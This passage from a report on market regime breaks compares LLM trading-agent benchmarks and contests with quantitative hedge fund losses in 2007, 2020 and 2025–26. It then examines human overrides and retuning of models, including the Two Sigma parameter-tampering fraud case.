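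When Wang repeated those crash runs without headlines, the agents lost 15.9%, which was not statistically different from their loss with headlines. This is some evidence against the idea that language models can overcome the limits of price data by reading about a regime change as it happens. It is not decisive, because the feed contained only headlines naming the 56 companies, with at most three per share at each decision. Agents that had read broader news, such as reports of hospital admissions in northern Italy, might have done better.

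Human instructions changed the agents' behaviour far more. Wang added one sentence to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, asking it to keep 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or hostile. The share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and its worst drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. In an earlier pilot with three models, four risk rules raised returns by 7.3 points on average, although the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 14.5. Most of the gain came from how much stock the agents held and when, with very little from which shares they picked.

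Writing such a rule is a small recalibration, because it changes the risk limits but not the model. Wang fixed the rules before each run, so the experiment doesn't show that a person could have chosen the right moment to introduce them. The rules also came from someone who knew how 2020 and 2022 had turned out.

### Live tests in 2025

A live test removes the risk of leakage, since a model's training data can't include events that haven't happened yet. Most live tests use real prices but simulated money.

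*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided its money between 15 large US shares and cash, and all of them made a profit, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. The same models also bet on Polymarket, where people trade contracts on events such as an interest-rate rise or a ceasefire, and 17 of the 21 lost money there. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

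The agents did react to the market. When technology shares rallied in late August, the average portion of their portfolios held in cash fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. On 10 October, when shares dropped sharply after a threat of new US tariffs on China, every agent lost money, and most then moved into cash. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it already held a lot of cash, but it finished the 50 days with the second-lowest return of the 21. Speed mattered little for shares, since the average return barely changed when Yu and colleagues recalculated it using positions that were two days out of date.

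*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the same sharp fall. Its six models could search the web and traded without further guidance. From 1 October to 7 November they traded the Nasdaq-100 shares hourly and 50 large Chinese shares daily, and from 1 to 14 November they traded ten cryptocurrencies.

| | US shares | Chinese shares | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.6% | 1.3% | −14.8% |
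| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.4% | −1.2% | −12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 0.8% | −15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | −3.5% | −16.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.4% | −3.9% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1% | −1.5% | −18.6% |
| Market index | 1.9% | 1.7% | −14.3% |

On 10 October, DeepSeek-V3.1 found the tariff threat in a web search during the trading day. It cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, bought shares in food and electricity producers, and avoided much of the fall. But two weeks later, when the Shanghai market rose to a ten-year high, the same model was holding Chinese banks and energy companies because of one unverified article. In the November crypto crash, it held up to 41% in cash and was the only model to beat the index, while Gemini 2.5 Flash waited for news and kept its holdings as prices fell.

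DeepSeek-V3.1 was also in the test by Yu and colleagues, where it was one of the worst performers on 10 October. The same model avoided that day's fall in one test and took it in full in the other, depending on its tools, trading schedule and holdings. These results don't justify calling the model itself good or bad at handling breaks.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four agent designs in a test called Agent Market Arena. Each design was run with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether once a day in August and September 2025. The design affected the results more than the model did. One design, which imitates a hedge fund with many specialist roles, produced identical results whichever model it used. It lost 29% on Tesla while the stock rose 47%.

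In Qian and colleagues' tests, none of the 20 combinations beat buying and holding on Tesla, and only two did on Bitcoin. These results don't support their claim that the agents consistently beat buying and holding. The most successful Bitcoin agent sold near two short-term peaks in August, but it was betting on a fall when the price jumped on 28 and 29 September. Qian and colleagues report that all the agents misjudged that reversal.

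### Contests with real money

The company Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which each model gets $10,000 and trades on its own. In the first season, which lasted just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies with the same prompts. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro with $5,445, Grok with $4,208 and GPT-5 with $4,126. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the rest, and that Claude rarely did so.

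The next round, season 1.5, moved to US shares. The student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* records that it ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025 with eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only Grok 4.20 made money, according to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026). Qwen3 Max, which had won a month earlier, lost money.

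ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Nof1 was preparing a second season, in which the models could search the web and think for longer. Nof1's founder said that handing a language model money and letting it trade was "not a thing yet".

Larger numbers of agents haven't produced better results. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* adds a second group to the 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency in early 2026. From June to August, user-created agents traded crypto futures, mostly with simulated $10,000 accounts. As a group, they lost money and did worse than a matched sample of ordinary investors. Neither group of agents showed any ability to predict the direction of prices.

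### Sampling error

A Sharpe ratio measured over a few weeks is mostly luck. Over n days, the ratio of the average daily return to its volatility has a standard error of about 1/√n. Converting to annual terms multiplies this by √252, so the standard error of the annual ratio is roughly

√(252/n)

This assumes independent daily returns and ignores a small correction for estimating the volatility.

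| Test | Trading days | Standard error of the Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 9 | 5.3 |
| AI-Trader, US shares | 28 | 3.0 |
| Agent Market Arena, shares | 42 | 2.4 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 | 2.2 |
| Wang's 2026 backtest | 217 | 1.1 |

An agent's measured Sharpe ratio must be about twice its standard error before anyone can be fairly confident that the true ratio isn't zero. For LiveTradeBench that means 4.4, and the best of the 21 models reached 2.64 on shares. Reaching the same confidence for an agent whose true ratio was 1, which is very good, would take nearly four years of daily returns.

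Comparisons between models are more precise, because the models hold similar stocks and so share much of their luck. If ρ is the correlation between two models' daily returns over n days, the standard error of the difference is √(2(1 − ρ) × 252/n). With a correlation of 0.9 and 50 days, it is 1.0. GPT-4.1's ratio of 2.64 is therefore two standard errors above the lowest, 0.60, but these are the extremes of 21 models. If all 21 were equally skilled, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 2.7 between the best and the worst, which is larger than the observed gap of 2.04. If the correlation were 0.97, that average would drop to 1.5, and part of the ranking could be real.

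The other rankings are no more reliable. In *AI-Trader*, MiniMax-M2 gained 9.6% on US shares with a volatility of 25% a year, or 8.5% over 28 trading days, so the gain is only 1.1 standard deviations from zero. In Agent Market Arena, the best agent on Tesla had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, a negligible improvement on the 6.00 from holding the share. The gap of nearly 11 points between that agent and the hedge-fund design is large enough to be statistically significant. But it arose mainly because the agent bet on a share that rose 47% and the hedge-fund design bet against it, and the hedge-fund design came first on BioMarin and Ether.

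Even a year isn't enough to rank models. Wang found that two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

The findings that don't depend on ranking are more reliable. On average, across many runs and several models, Wang's agents returned to the market late after the 2020 crash. In Alpha Arena's first season, Grok and GPT-5 each lost more than half their money in just over two weeks, which also reflects how they sized their positions, however good their forecasts were.

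### One break or many

Any of these tests can show what an agent did in one episode, such as DeepSeek's search on 10 October, but showing that an agent adapts reliably takes many episodes. If an agent with no skill has an even chance of responding well to any given break, it will respond well to three in a row one time in eight, and it takes five in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Fifty trading days seldom contain more than one serious break, and the twenty years in FINSABER contain a single bear year.

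Researchers can create as many breaks as they want in simulated markets. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated crypto trading under four increasingly severe forms of market manipulation, and concluded that current agents lack genuine market adaptation. But manipulation is a narrow kind of change, and an agent that fails under it could still cope with a rise in interest rates.

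Quantitative funds have traded through more real regime changes than any of these agents, and some of them lost heavily. People were in charge of the funds throughout, so their record shows how trading systems perform with human oversight rather than without it.

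## How model-driven funds fared when markets broke

Quantitative funds can lose a lot of money in a few days without any change in the companies whose shares they own. Their models learn from much the same data, so the funds often choose the same shares, which traders call crowding. When one fund has to sell, the prices of those shares fall, and the other funds' risk rules may make them sell too. This deleveraging spiral has caused some of the worst losses on record, and retraining a model does little to stop it.

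### How one fund's selling spreads

Suppose ten funds each invest $100m of their investors' money and another $300m that they have borrowed. Each has a leverage of 4, because its positions are worth four times its capital. Following their models, all ten funds have bought the same shares. Every $100m of selling lowers the price by 0.5%, and each fund must sell whenever its leverage rises above 4.

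One fund closes because of losses elsewhere and sells its entire $400m of positions, which lowers the price by 2%. Each of the other nine funds loses $8m, leaving it with $392m of positions and $92m of capital. Its leverage has risen from 4 to 4.26, so it has to sell $24m of positions to get back to 4. The nine funds' combined sales lower the price again, which triggers another round of selling.

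| Round | Total sold | Fall in price | Capital left in each of the nine funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closing fund sells | $400m | 2.00% | $92.0m |
| First forced sale | $216m | 1.08% | $88.0m |
| Second forced sale | $107m | 0.54% | $86.1m |
| Third forced sale | $51m | 0.26% | $85.3m |
| All later sales | $44m | 0.22% | $84.5m |

The closing fund's sale cost the others 8% of their capital, and the forced sales nearly doubled the loss to 15.5%. At the start, each round is larger or smaller than the last by a factor of about

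q = (L − 1) × m

where L is leverage and m is how far the price would fall if the remaining funds sold everything they hold. Here m is 18%, so q is 0.54 and the spiral dies out. With a leverage of 6, the funds would hold more shares, m would be 27% and q would be 1.35. Each round would then be larger than the one before, until outside buyers stepped in or the funds ran out of capital.

The same thing happens at a leverage of 4 if there are 18 remaining funds instead of nine, since q is then 1.08. A fund can therefore become unsafe because other funds have bought the same shares, even if its own model hasn't changed. It can't see their positions, so it may find no warning in its own data.

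Many quantitative funds are market-neutral, meaning they balance the shares they own with short positions of similar size. In a spiral, forced selling lowers the prices of the shares they own and forced buying raises the prices of the shares they have sold short, so they can lose on both sides even when the market as a whole barely moves.

Selling early helps a single fund, but if all ten funds adopted a faster rule, the spiral would start earlier. Retraining a model during the spiral is also risky, for the same reason as refitting one on data from the March 2020 rush for cash.

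### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of quantitative long-short equity funds suffered losses without precedent. Outsiders couldn't see the funds' trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the kind such funds used. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight on each share is

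−(r − r̄)/N

where r is the share's return the day before, r̄ is the average return and N is the number of shares.

The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. Real funds used leverage to make such small returns worthwhile. With $4 of shares owned and $4 sold short for every dollar of capital, a fund would have lost 25% by Thursday evening. Holding its positions through Friday would have reduced the loss to about 7%, while selling out on Thursday night would have left it with the full 25% loss.

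Khandani and Lo hypothesized that one or more large market-neutral portfolios had been sold off very quickly. They thought the seller was probably a fund with many strategies or a bank's trading desk, which had to raise cash after a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral) or a decision to cut risk. The first losses then put pressure on funds with similar portfolios.

*What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, a later paper by Khandani and Lo (2011), used records of individual transactions and portfolios based on five measures of value. It traced the trouble back to July and found that it lasted until the end of the year. It also identified two bursts of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 am on 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 pm. Both began with financial companies' shares and with portfolios built on book-to-market ratios and earnings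 momentum, two signals that many funds used.

In a second simulation, Khandani and Lo tested a fast market-making strategy, which lost heavily that week but made money before and after it. They infer that real market makers withdrew their capital starting on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers to absorb the forced sales, which may explain why prices moved so far. In the ten-fund example, each $100m of selling would then lower the price by more than 0.5%.

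The reconstruction is convincing on the timing, but nobody has confirmed who sold first or why, and the researchers call parts of it conjecture.

The episode is also weak evidence for the value of faster detection. By Wednesday night, any manager or monitoring program would have detected a problem. It was harder to decide whether the change would last, and a highly leveraged fund's lenders could make that decision before its manager did. A model that retrained itself on Thursday night would have had three days of evidence that its signal now worked in reverse, just before the strategy's best day of the week.

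### Renaissance's two results in 2020

Renaissance Technologies is one of the most successful quantitative firms. Its Medallion fund, which is open almost exclusively to its staff, reportedly gained 76% in 2020. Its funds for outside investors lost about a fifth to a third of their value that year, although US shares ended the year higher.

In a letter that Bloomberg reported, the firm told investors that the funds had hedged too little during the March crash, and that the models had then overcompensated by hedging too much during the rebound from April to June. Hedging here means holding short positions to offset losses when the market falls.

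Such an overcorrection can do serious damage. US shares fell about 34% between 19 February and 23 March, then rose about 68% by the end of December. A fund with a steady 40% exposure to the market would have gained about 10% over the whole period. A fund with 60% exposure in the crash and 20% in the rebound would have lost about 10%, even though the average of the two is also 40%.

The same arithmetic suggests that the explanation is incomplete. To lose a third of its value from hedging errors alone, a fund would have had to go through the entire crash unhedged and then miss the entire rebound, unless its exposure was above 100% or it bet against the market during the recovery. It seems more likely that the models' choice of shares lost money too. The firm giving this explanation was also trying to keep its investors, and blaming a freak year would reassure them more than blaming a broken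 model.

Medallion's gain shows that some models trained on past data could cope with 2020. Medallion trades much faster than the outside funds, so it makes far more separate bets in a month and gets evidence about each signal sooner. That fits the theory of detection, although the funds differ in other ways and outsiders can't tell how much speed mattered. It also isn't publicly known whether the overcompensation came from an automatic update or from a change that someone at Renaissance approved. Either way, it resembles the behavior of Wang's language-model agents, which sold in the crash and were slow to buy back.

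### The slow losses of 2025

The losses of summer 2025 built up gradually. In the commentary *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that broad markets gained 8% in under two months, while equity funds that combine long and short positions lost an estimated 4%. Sury blames crowded positions, but a rally in the kind of shares that models sell short would produce the same returns even if no fund had been forced to trade.

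A manager looking only at one fund would have struggled to tell that anything had changed. The CUSUM equations imply that a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 5% a year would have a 4% drawdown through luck alone about once every 14 months. The average of many funds is less volatile than any one of them, and if its volatility were 3%, luck would produce a 4% drawdown only about once every five years. The bank that lends to all these funds therefore had much better evidence of a change than any of the funds did, at least on these assumed volatilities.

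Systematic, or quantitative, funds lost about 1.8% in the first four trading days of October 2025, according to a Goldman Sachs note that Mackenzie described for Reuters. It was one of their worst four-day runs in almost two years, and it happened because funds rushed to drop the same bets at once. Crowded positions in US shares hurt them again in January 2026. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) gives two banks' estimates of the losses, which depend heavily on which funds each bank serves. Goldman estimated about 1% for long-short funds over ten days, and UBS estimated about 2.8% for US-focused funds over two weeks.

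### The sell-offs of 2026

Systematic funds had gained 14.4% in 2026 by 22 June, but their gain for the year shrank to 10.8% by early July as crowded trades reversed, Mackenzie and Cooper reported for Reuters, using Goldman's figures.

Goldman follows three broad groups of funds: fundamental long-short funds, where people choose shares by studying companies; systematic long-short funds, where models choose them; and multi-strategy funds, which combine many teams of both kinds. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they did so on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds hit by AI sell-off as Asia-focused managers lead losses*, which summarises a Reuters report. It happened again on 22 October, when all three groups lost more than 1% for the first time since the pandemic, as Hedgeweek's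 *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* reports.

The timing is unlikely to be chance. If such days had been equally likely at any time since mid-2020, the probability of three separate episodes all falling in 2026 would be about 1 in 500. But Goldman presumably chose the 0.8% threshold after seeing the losses, which makes the result look more striking than it is. Losses also cross a fixed threshold more easily when markets are volatile or funds have more leverage, so the count doesn't prove that the three groups' positions had become more alike.

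Other evidence does suggest this, though. Goldman's clients sold AI-related shares five days in a row from 8 to 14 October, cancelling out all their net purchases since the start of 2025. In *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), the investment manager Bruno Schneller argued that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

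In February, the trigger was a new legal tool based on Anthropic's Claude, which made investors worry about companies that AI might disrupt, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer sharp losses amid AI-led tech sell-off*. In October, the triggers were doubts that spending on AI data centres would pay off and higher-than-expected US inflation. A model trained on earlier prices had no example of an event like February's, though inflation surprises had many precedents.

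#### October

Over all of October, systematic funds lost 3.6% and fundamental funds lost 3.5%. It was the first month in Goldman's data, which start in 2016, in which both lost more than 3%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. Goldman's clients sold four times as much stock from their holdings as they sold in new short positions, which is consistent with a retreat from crowded positions. Their net leverage fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4%.

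Market-neutral funds are supposed to be safe from a fall in the market, but an index of equity market-neutral funds from the research firm PivotalPath lost 2.48% in October, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* attributes the equity funds' losses to crowded AI positions and a reversal of momentum. The result was among the weakest tenth of months in the past decade, so a month this bad happens about once a year. The gap between the better and worse managers was 3.66 percentage points, so some funds must have avoided most of the damage.

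The losses in China were much larger. All six types of quantitative strategy that only buy shares lost more than 10% in October, and those that follow the CSI 1000 index of smaller companies lost 16.7%, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). These losses are weak evidence about the models' performance, because such funds hold nearly the same shares as an index and use models only to choose small departures from it. They fall when the index falls, and in October the index had its worst month in over a decade.

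The difference between a fund's return and its index's is a better measure of the models. All six types of fund did worse than their index, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and market-neutral strategies lost between 3% and 5%. So the models did fail that month, but they caused the smaller part of the headline losses. Even after that month, funds that follow the CSI 2000 were still 18.5 percentage points ahead of it for 2026.

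#### November

The sell-off worsened on 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, its sharpest drop since March 2020. In the week to 20 November the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 10% and hedge funds lost more than 3%, their worst week since April 2025, according to JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

Volatility-control funds contributed a great deal of the selling. These funds set their holding of shares by a formula:

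share of portfolio in stocks = target volatility / recent volatility

If a fund targets 10% volatility and the recent volatility of shares rises from 12.5% to 25%, the fund cuts its shareholding from 80% to 40% of the portfolio. It needs no forecast, and nobody has to approve each sale. Volatility-targeting funds had sold about $400bn of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, which summarises a late-November Bloomberg report.

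Xia and colleagues list this volatility scaling among the ways to limit a trading system's losses. It can protect one fund well, but when many funds use it with a lot of money, their sales may increase volatility, which then triggers more sales. This can happen even if every model is working properly, because the scaling is a simple rule outside the model.

Trend-following funds buy futures on markets that have been rising and sell futures on those that have been falling. By late November they were betting on further falls in all the main US share indices. Goldman's traders used a model of how such funds behave to forecast that they would sell another $68bn of shares worldwide over the next five trading days, but nobody has published what the funds actually sold. The Nasdaq 100 was moving by 3% to 6% a day, so a trend could reverse before a fund had finished adjusting to it.

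The market then turned, and the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025, *Hedge Funds Return to Buying U.S. Stocks* (2026) reports. Over the whole of November, funds in the category that includes trend followers lost 2.86%, and quantitative equity funds that take a view on the market's direction lost 3.31%. Market-neutral equity funds gained 0.80%. These figures, from the data firm HFR, appear in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slip in November as macro leads losses* and may change as more funds report. They suggest that funds using models to choose between shares recovered a little, while those using models to bet on the market's direction kept losing money.

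China had no such recovery. Some quantitative strategies that invest in small and mid-sized companies lost nearly another 9% in November, and funds' lead over their indices also shrank, according to Caixin's *全球对冲基金连续三月下跌 中国部分量化策略11月跌9%* (2026).

### Whether funds run by people did better

In October 2026, fundamental funds lost 3.5% and systematic funds lost 3.6%, a difference too small to be meaningful given how roughly a bank can measure these losses. This suggests that human judgement is not a reliable defence when a market regime breaks.

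Results for individual funds varied far more. D1 Capital's stock portfolio, which is picked by people, lost 4.4% in October, and the flagship fund of the technology investor Whale Rock lost about 8%. The quantitative firm DE Shaw made 0.7% in its Composite fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. Models look better in a comparison of these three funds. The comparison changes when November is included, and Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff* makes it possible to follow some funds through both months.

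| Fund | October | November | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Wellington (multi-strategy) | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Millennium (multi-strategy) | −2.3% | 0.9% | −1.4% |
| Balyasny (multi-strategy) | −3.4% | 1.5% | −2.0% |
| Quantedge (quantitative) | 7.2% | −9.4% | −2.9% |

Quantedge did best of the four in October but worst over the two months combined. It was still up 45% for the year. Someone judging it at the end of October might have concluded that its models had adapted very well. Coatue, known for its human stock pickers, gained 5.1% in November.

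Human managers also cut their risk late. By 20 November, managers of equity long-short funds had reduced their net exposure almost to its lowest level since before the pandemic. Goldman's clients had also added to their bets against index funds at one of the fastest weekly rates in ten years. The S&P 500 then had its best week since April 2025. Some managers bought back that week, mostly through index products, but as a group they had behaved much like the volatility-control formula.

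In a 2017 study, Campbell Harvey, an adviser to the fund manager Man Group, and three of its staff compared systematic hedge funds with discretionary ones, in which people make the decisions, from 1996 to 2014. After adjusting for volatility and exposure to well-known sources of return, the researchers found that the two kinds performed about equally well. Man Group sells systematic funds, so it had an interest in that result. The study also averages over good and bad years, so the two kinds could still have behaved very differently in the few months after a market break.

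Simona Abis compared quantitative and discretionary US mutual funds. In Abis's theory, quantitative funds can process more information but are less flexible when conditions change. The data fit this theory. Quantitative funds held more shares and crowded into the same trades more often, while discretionary funds switched from picking shares in expansions to timing the market in recessions. Discretionary funds also did better in recessions.

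Abis's findings are the best evidence from fund returns that people help when a regime changes, but they rest on only two recessions, in 2001 and 2007 to 2009, and a recession isn't the same as a break in the market. The quantitative funds also used older technology. Few of their models would have retrained themselves often, and none could process news as a language model does, so the inflexibility Abis found may have been a limit of that technology.

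Funds that advertise their use of AI have a short record. Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found in 2022 that AI-powered mutual funds did better than similar funds run by people but did not beat the market. They attributed the advantage to lower trading costs, better stock picking and fewer of the biases that affect human investors, such as holding losing shares too long. There were only a few such funds, and the label covers very different uses of AI.

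### What returns leave out

None of these comparisons tests a system with human recalibration against one without it, because people oversee the quantitative funds too. Many fundamental funds also use models to control risk. The labels "systematic" and "discretionary" describe whether a model or a person usually picks the trades, so a fund that retrains its model every night gets the same label as one that hasn't changed its model in three years.

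Returns alone also aren't enough to tell crowding from a structural break. Losses from crowding should be concentrated in shares that similar funds own, and prices should recover once the forced selling ends. Losses from a structural break should continue, and should also hit funds whose positions no one else holds. Crowding explains August 2007 well for the fast strategy, which recovered most of its loss in a day, but less well for the slower ones, which had trouble until December. The autumn of 2026 is still too recent to classify. Market-neutral funds gained in November, which suggests crowding, but they recovered only part of their losses, and the doubts about AI spending could prove to be a lasting change in what investors will pay for.

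Crowding and structural breaks need different remedies. A fund in crowded trades needs less leverage, or positions that others don't hold, before the selling starts, while a fund facing a structural break needs a new model. If a fund mistakes crowding for a break, it will retrain on distorted prices and sell near the bottom.

Crowding could also get worse as more funds use language models. Sury cites research by the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira which found that trading agents built on similar models respond to the same signals in similar ways. If dozens of funds use the same two or three models to analyze the same company reports, they may end up in the same positions. No real sell-off has yet been traced to this. But such crowding would weaken the case for leaving recalibration to the models, because if they all detect a break at the same time and respond in the same way, the funds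 will all try to sell at once and none of them will be buying.

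## What happens when people override or retune models

An intervention helps if the fund does better than it would have with the model left alone, but funds rarely publish that comparison. Most accounts of overrides are therefore anecdotes about what somebody changed and what happened next, which are weak evidence that the change helped.

### Overrides in real crises

Gregory Zuckerman's history of Renaissance Technologies, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), describes how the firm's founder, Jim Simons, overrode its trading model in August 2007. The Medallion fund was losing heavily, and Simons had its positions cut, although some colleagues wanted to leave the model alone. The model's signals soon worked again. Some staff complained that the cut had cost the fund profits, and Simons replied that he would do it again.

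Both sides may have had a point, since the staff were thinking about profit and Simons about whether the fund would survive. Like insurance, selling early loses money most of the time but can be worth the cost if there is even a small chance that lenders will close a fund before prices recover.

Goldman Sachs took the opposite approach. On 13 August 2007 the bank and several outside investors put $3bn into its Global Equity Opportunities fund, which had lost roughly 30%. New cash lowers a fund's leverage without any selling. In the earlier example of ten crowded funds, each surviving fund first had to sell $24m of shares to return to its usual leverage. Adding $6m of capital would have done the same without pushing prices down for everyone else. But few funds have a parent company that will put in money during a panic.

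These two cases are unusually well documented. *Billion-dollar losses as quant funds battle volatility surge* reports that AQR, Barclays Global Investors and DE Shaw also disclosed significant losses that month, but a monthly loss doesn't show whether a manager cut, held or added to positions.

The need to intervene was much clearer in 2022. The Moscow Exchange stopped trading shares at the end of February, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and when it partly reopened in late March, foreign investors still couldn't sell. MSCI removed Russian shares from its emerging-market indices at a price of practically zero. On 8 March, the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading after a very sharp price rise and cancelled the trades already completed that day.

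A model that kept receiving the last Russian price would have measured very low volatility. Suppose it uses the volatility-control formula with returns from the past 20 days. After 15 days of frozen prices, three quarters of those returns are zero, measured volatility has halved and the formula doubles the position. Somebody had to remove such assets from the model's list, but this required no forecasting skill. A program that checks whether a market is open could do the same, if its developers had anticipated a closure.

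The tariff shock of April 2025 is a harder case, because markets stayed open and the models had valid prices. Jayendran Rajamony of Man Numeric, the quantitative equity unit of Man Group, argued that models can't capture some bold new policies and that people need to intervene to manage the risk. The Star's *Quant funds reap gains amid volatile market* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that one Man Numeric fund gained 18.7% in the first half of that year. It doesn't describe a specific override or estimate how much one earned. AQR's Adaptive Equity strategy gained 15.5% and the machine-learning fund Voleon Composition gained 12.8% over the same six months, so market conditions were good for quantitative stock funds in general.

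Many other managers took less risk. Hedgeweek's *Tariff turmoil has hedge fund managers contemplating trading timeout* describes teams cutting leverage, hedging and building up cash, and counting a month without losses as a success. Share prices started to recover after 8 April, so a manager who cut positions in the first week of the month had very little time to buy them back cheaply.

Reports on the AI sell-offs of 2026 are also weak evidence about overrides, because people were cutting positions that people, rather than models, had mostly chosen. Stock pickers "aggressively" left AI-related trades, according to a Goldman Sachs note described by Euronext (2026), and their selling took hedge fund leverage to its lowest level in a year.

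Sometimes a firm changes the model itself. The managers of Lynx Constellation, a systematic fund, adjusted how it builds its portfolio in early 2022, partly by relaxing penalty constraints. HedgeNordic (2026) reports gains of 18.4% in 2022, 10.5% in 2023, 9.9% in 2024, 12.5% in 2025 and 13.5% in the first quarter of 2026. The fund did well through several kinds of market, but without the old version's returns over the same years, nobody outside the firm can tell whether the adjustment helped. A trade publication is also more likely to write about a retuning that was followed by good returns.

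Renaissance considered changing its models after a loss. Its two funds for outside institutions lost 14.4% and 15.6% in October 2025, according to Institutional Investor. *Renaissance Reconsiders Its “Ignore the Noise” Playbook After Meme-Stock Whiplash*, a secondhand account of a Wall Street Journal story, links the review to swings in meme stocks, shares that small investors bid up together online. The affected fund rebounded quickly the next month, according to the same account. A model hurriedly refitted to the loss might have missed that rebound.

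### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Giving people access to a model's parameters is risky because they can use it for their own ends. In September 2025 US prosecutors charged Jian Wu, a former researcher at the quantitative firm Two Sigma, with fraud. They allege that Wu designed models, got them approved for trading and then secretly changed their parameters between 2021 and 2023. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, received about $23m in pay for one year as a result, and, once the firm discovered the scheme, made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, which remain allegations.

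Two Sigma stored the parameters of some of its models in a database, and staff had warned that numerous employees had unrestricted access to it. The US securities regulator said the firm took four years to address the warnings, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, Wu blamed them on weak controls and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

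In a civil complaint, the SEC alleges that Wu altered at least fourteen models so that they in effect copied other Two Sigma models, then presented them as sources of new forecasts (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025).

Copying a forecast can hurt a fund even if the original is good. Suppose a fund divides its money equally between ten models with independent returns, each with a volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The fund's volatility is 3.2% and its Sharpe ratio is 1.6. If, unknown to the fund's managers, four of the models copy a fifth, volatility rises to 5.5% and the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.9. Each model still looks as good on its own, so only comparing the models would reveal the problem.

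Two Sigma told clients that the changes had gained $450m for funds in which its employees invest alongside outsiders and lost $170m for other funds, mostly at clients' expense. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m* gives these figures, citing the Wall Street Journal. The firm repaid $165m to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90m in civil penalties, in a settlement that the SEC (2025) announced in January.

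A fund can't police model changes by looking at profits, because a reviewer who investigated only losing funds would have missed the altered models that made money. Better controls would have limited database write access to a few people, required a second person to approve any change after release, and automatically compared the live parameters with the approved ones. The same controls would suit a self-modifying system, whose program also needs permission to change parameters.

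Nobody has suggested that these changes were meant to adapt the models to a new regime, although they coincided with the rise in interest rates. The case therefore provides no evidence on whether honest recalibration works, but it does show that the power to recalibrate can cost clients money, in this case at least $165m before repayment.

### Human forecasts as an input

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, measured what human judgement adds to a machine's forecasts of share prices. They built an "AI analyst" from several machine-learning methods, including decision trees and a neural network. It learned from company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of companies' disclosures, but not from human analysts' forecasts. They then compared its 12-month forecasts with those brokerage analysts made at the same time. The paper's 2022 draft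 used about 948,000 forecasts from 11,341 analysts.

*Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (Maryland Smith Research, 2024) reports that the AI was more accurate than human analysts in 54.5% of cases between 2001 and 2018. Human analysts tend to be too optimistic, but using machine learning to remove such predictable biases raised the share of cases in which they beat the AI to only 46.5%.

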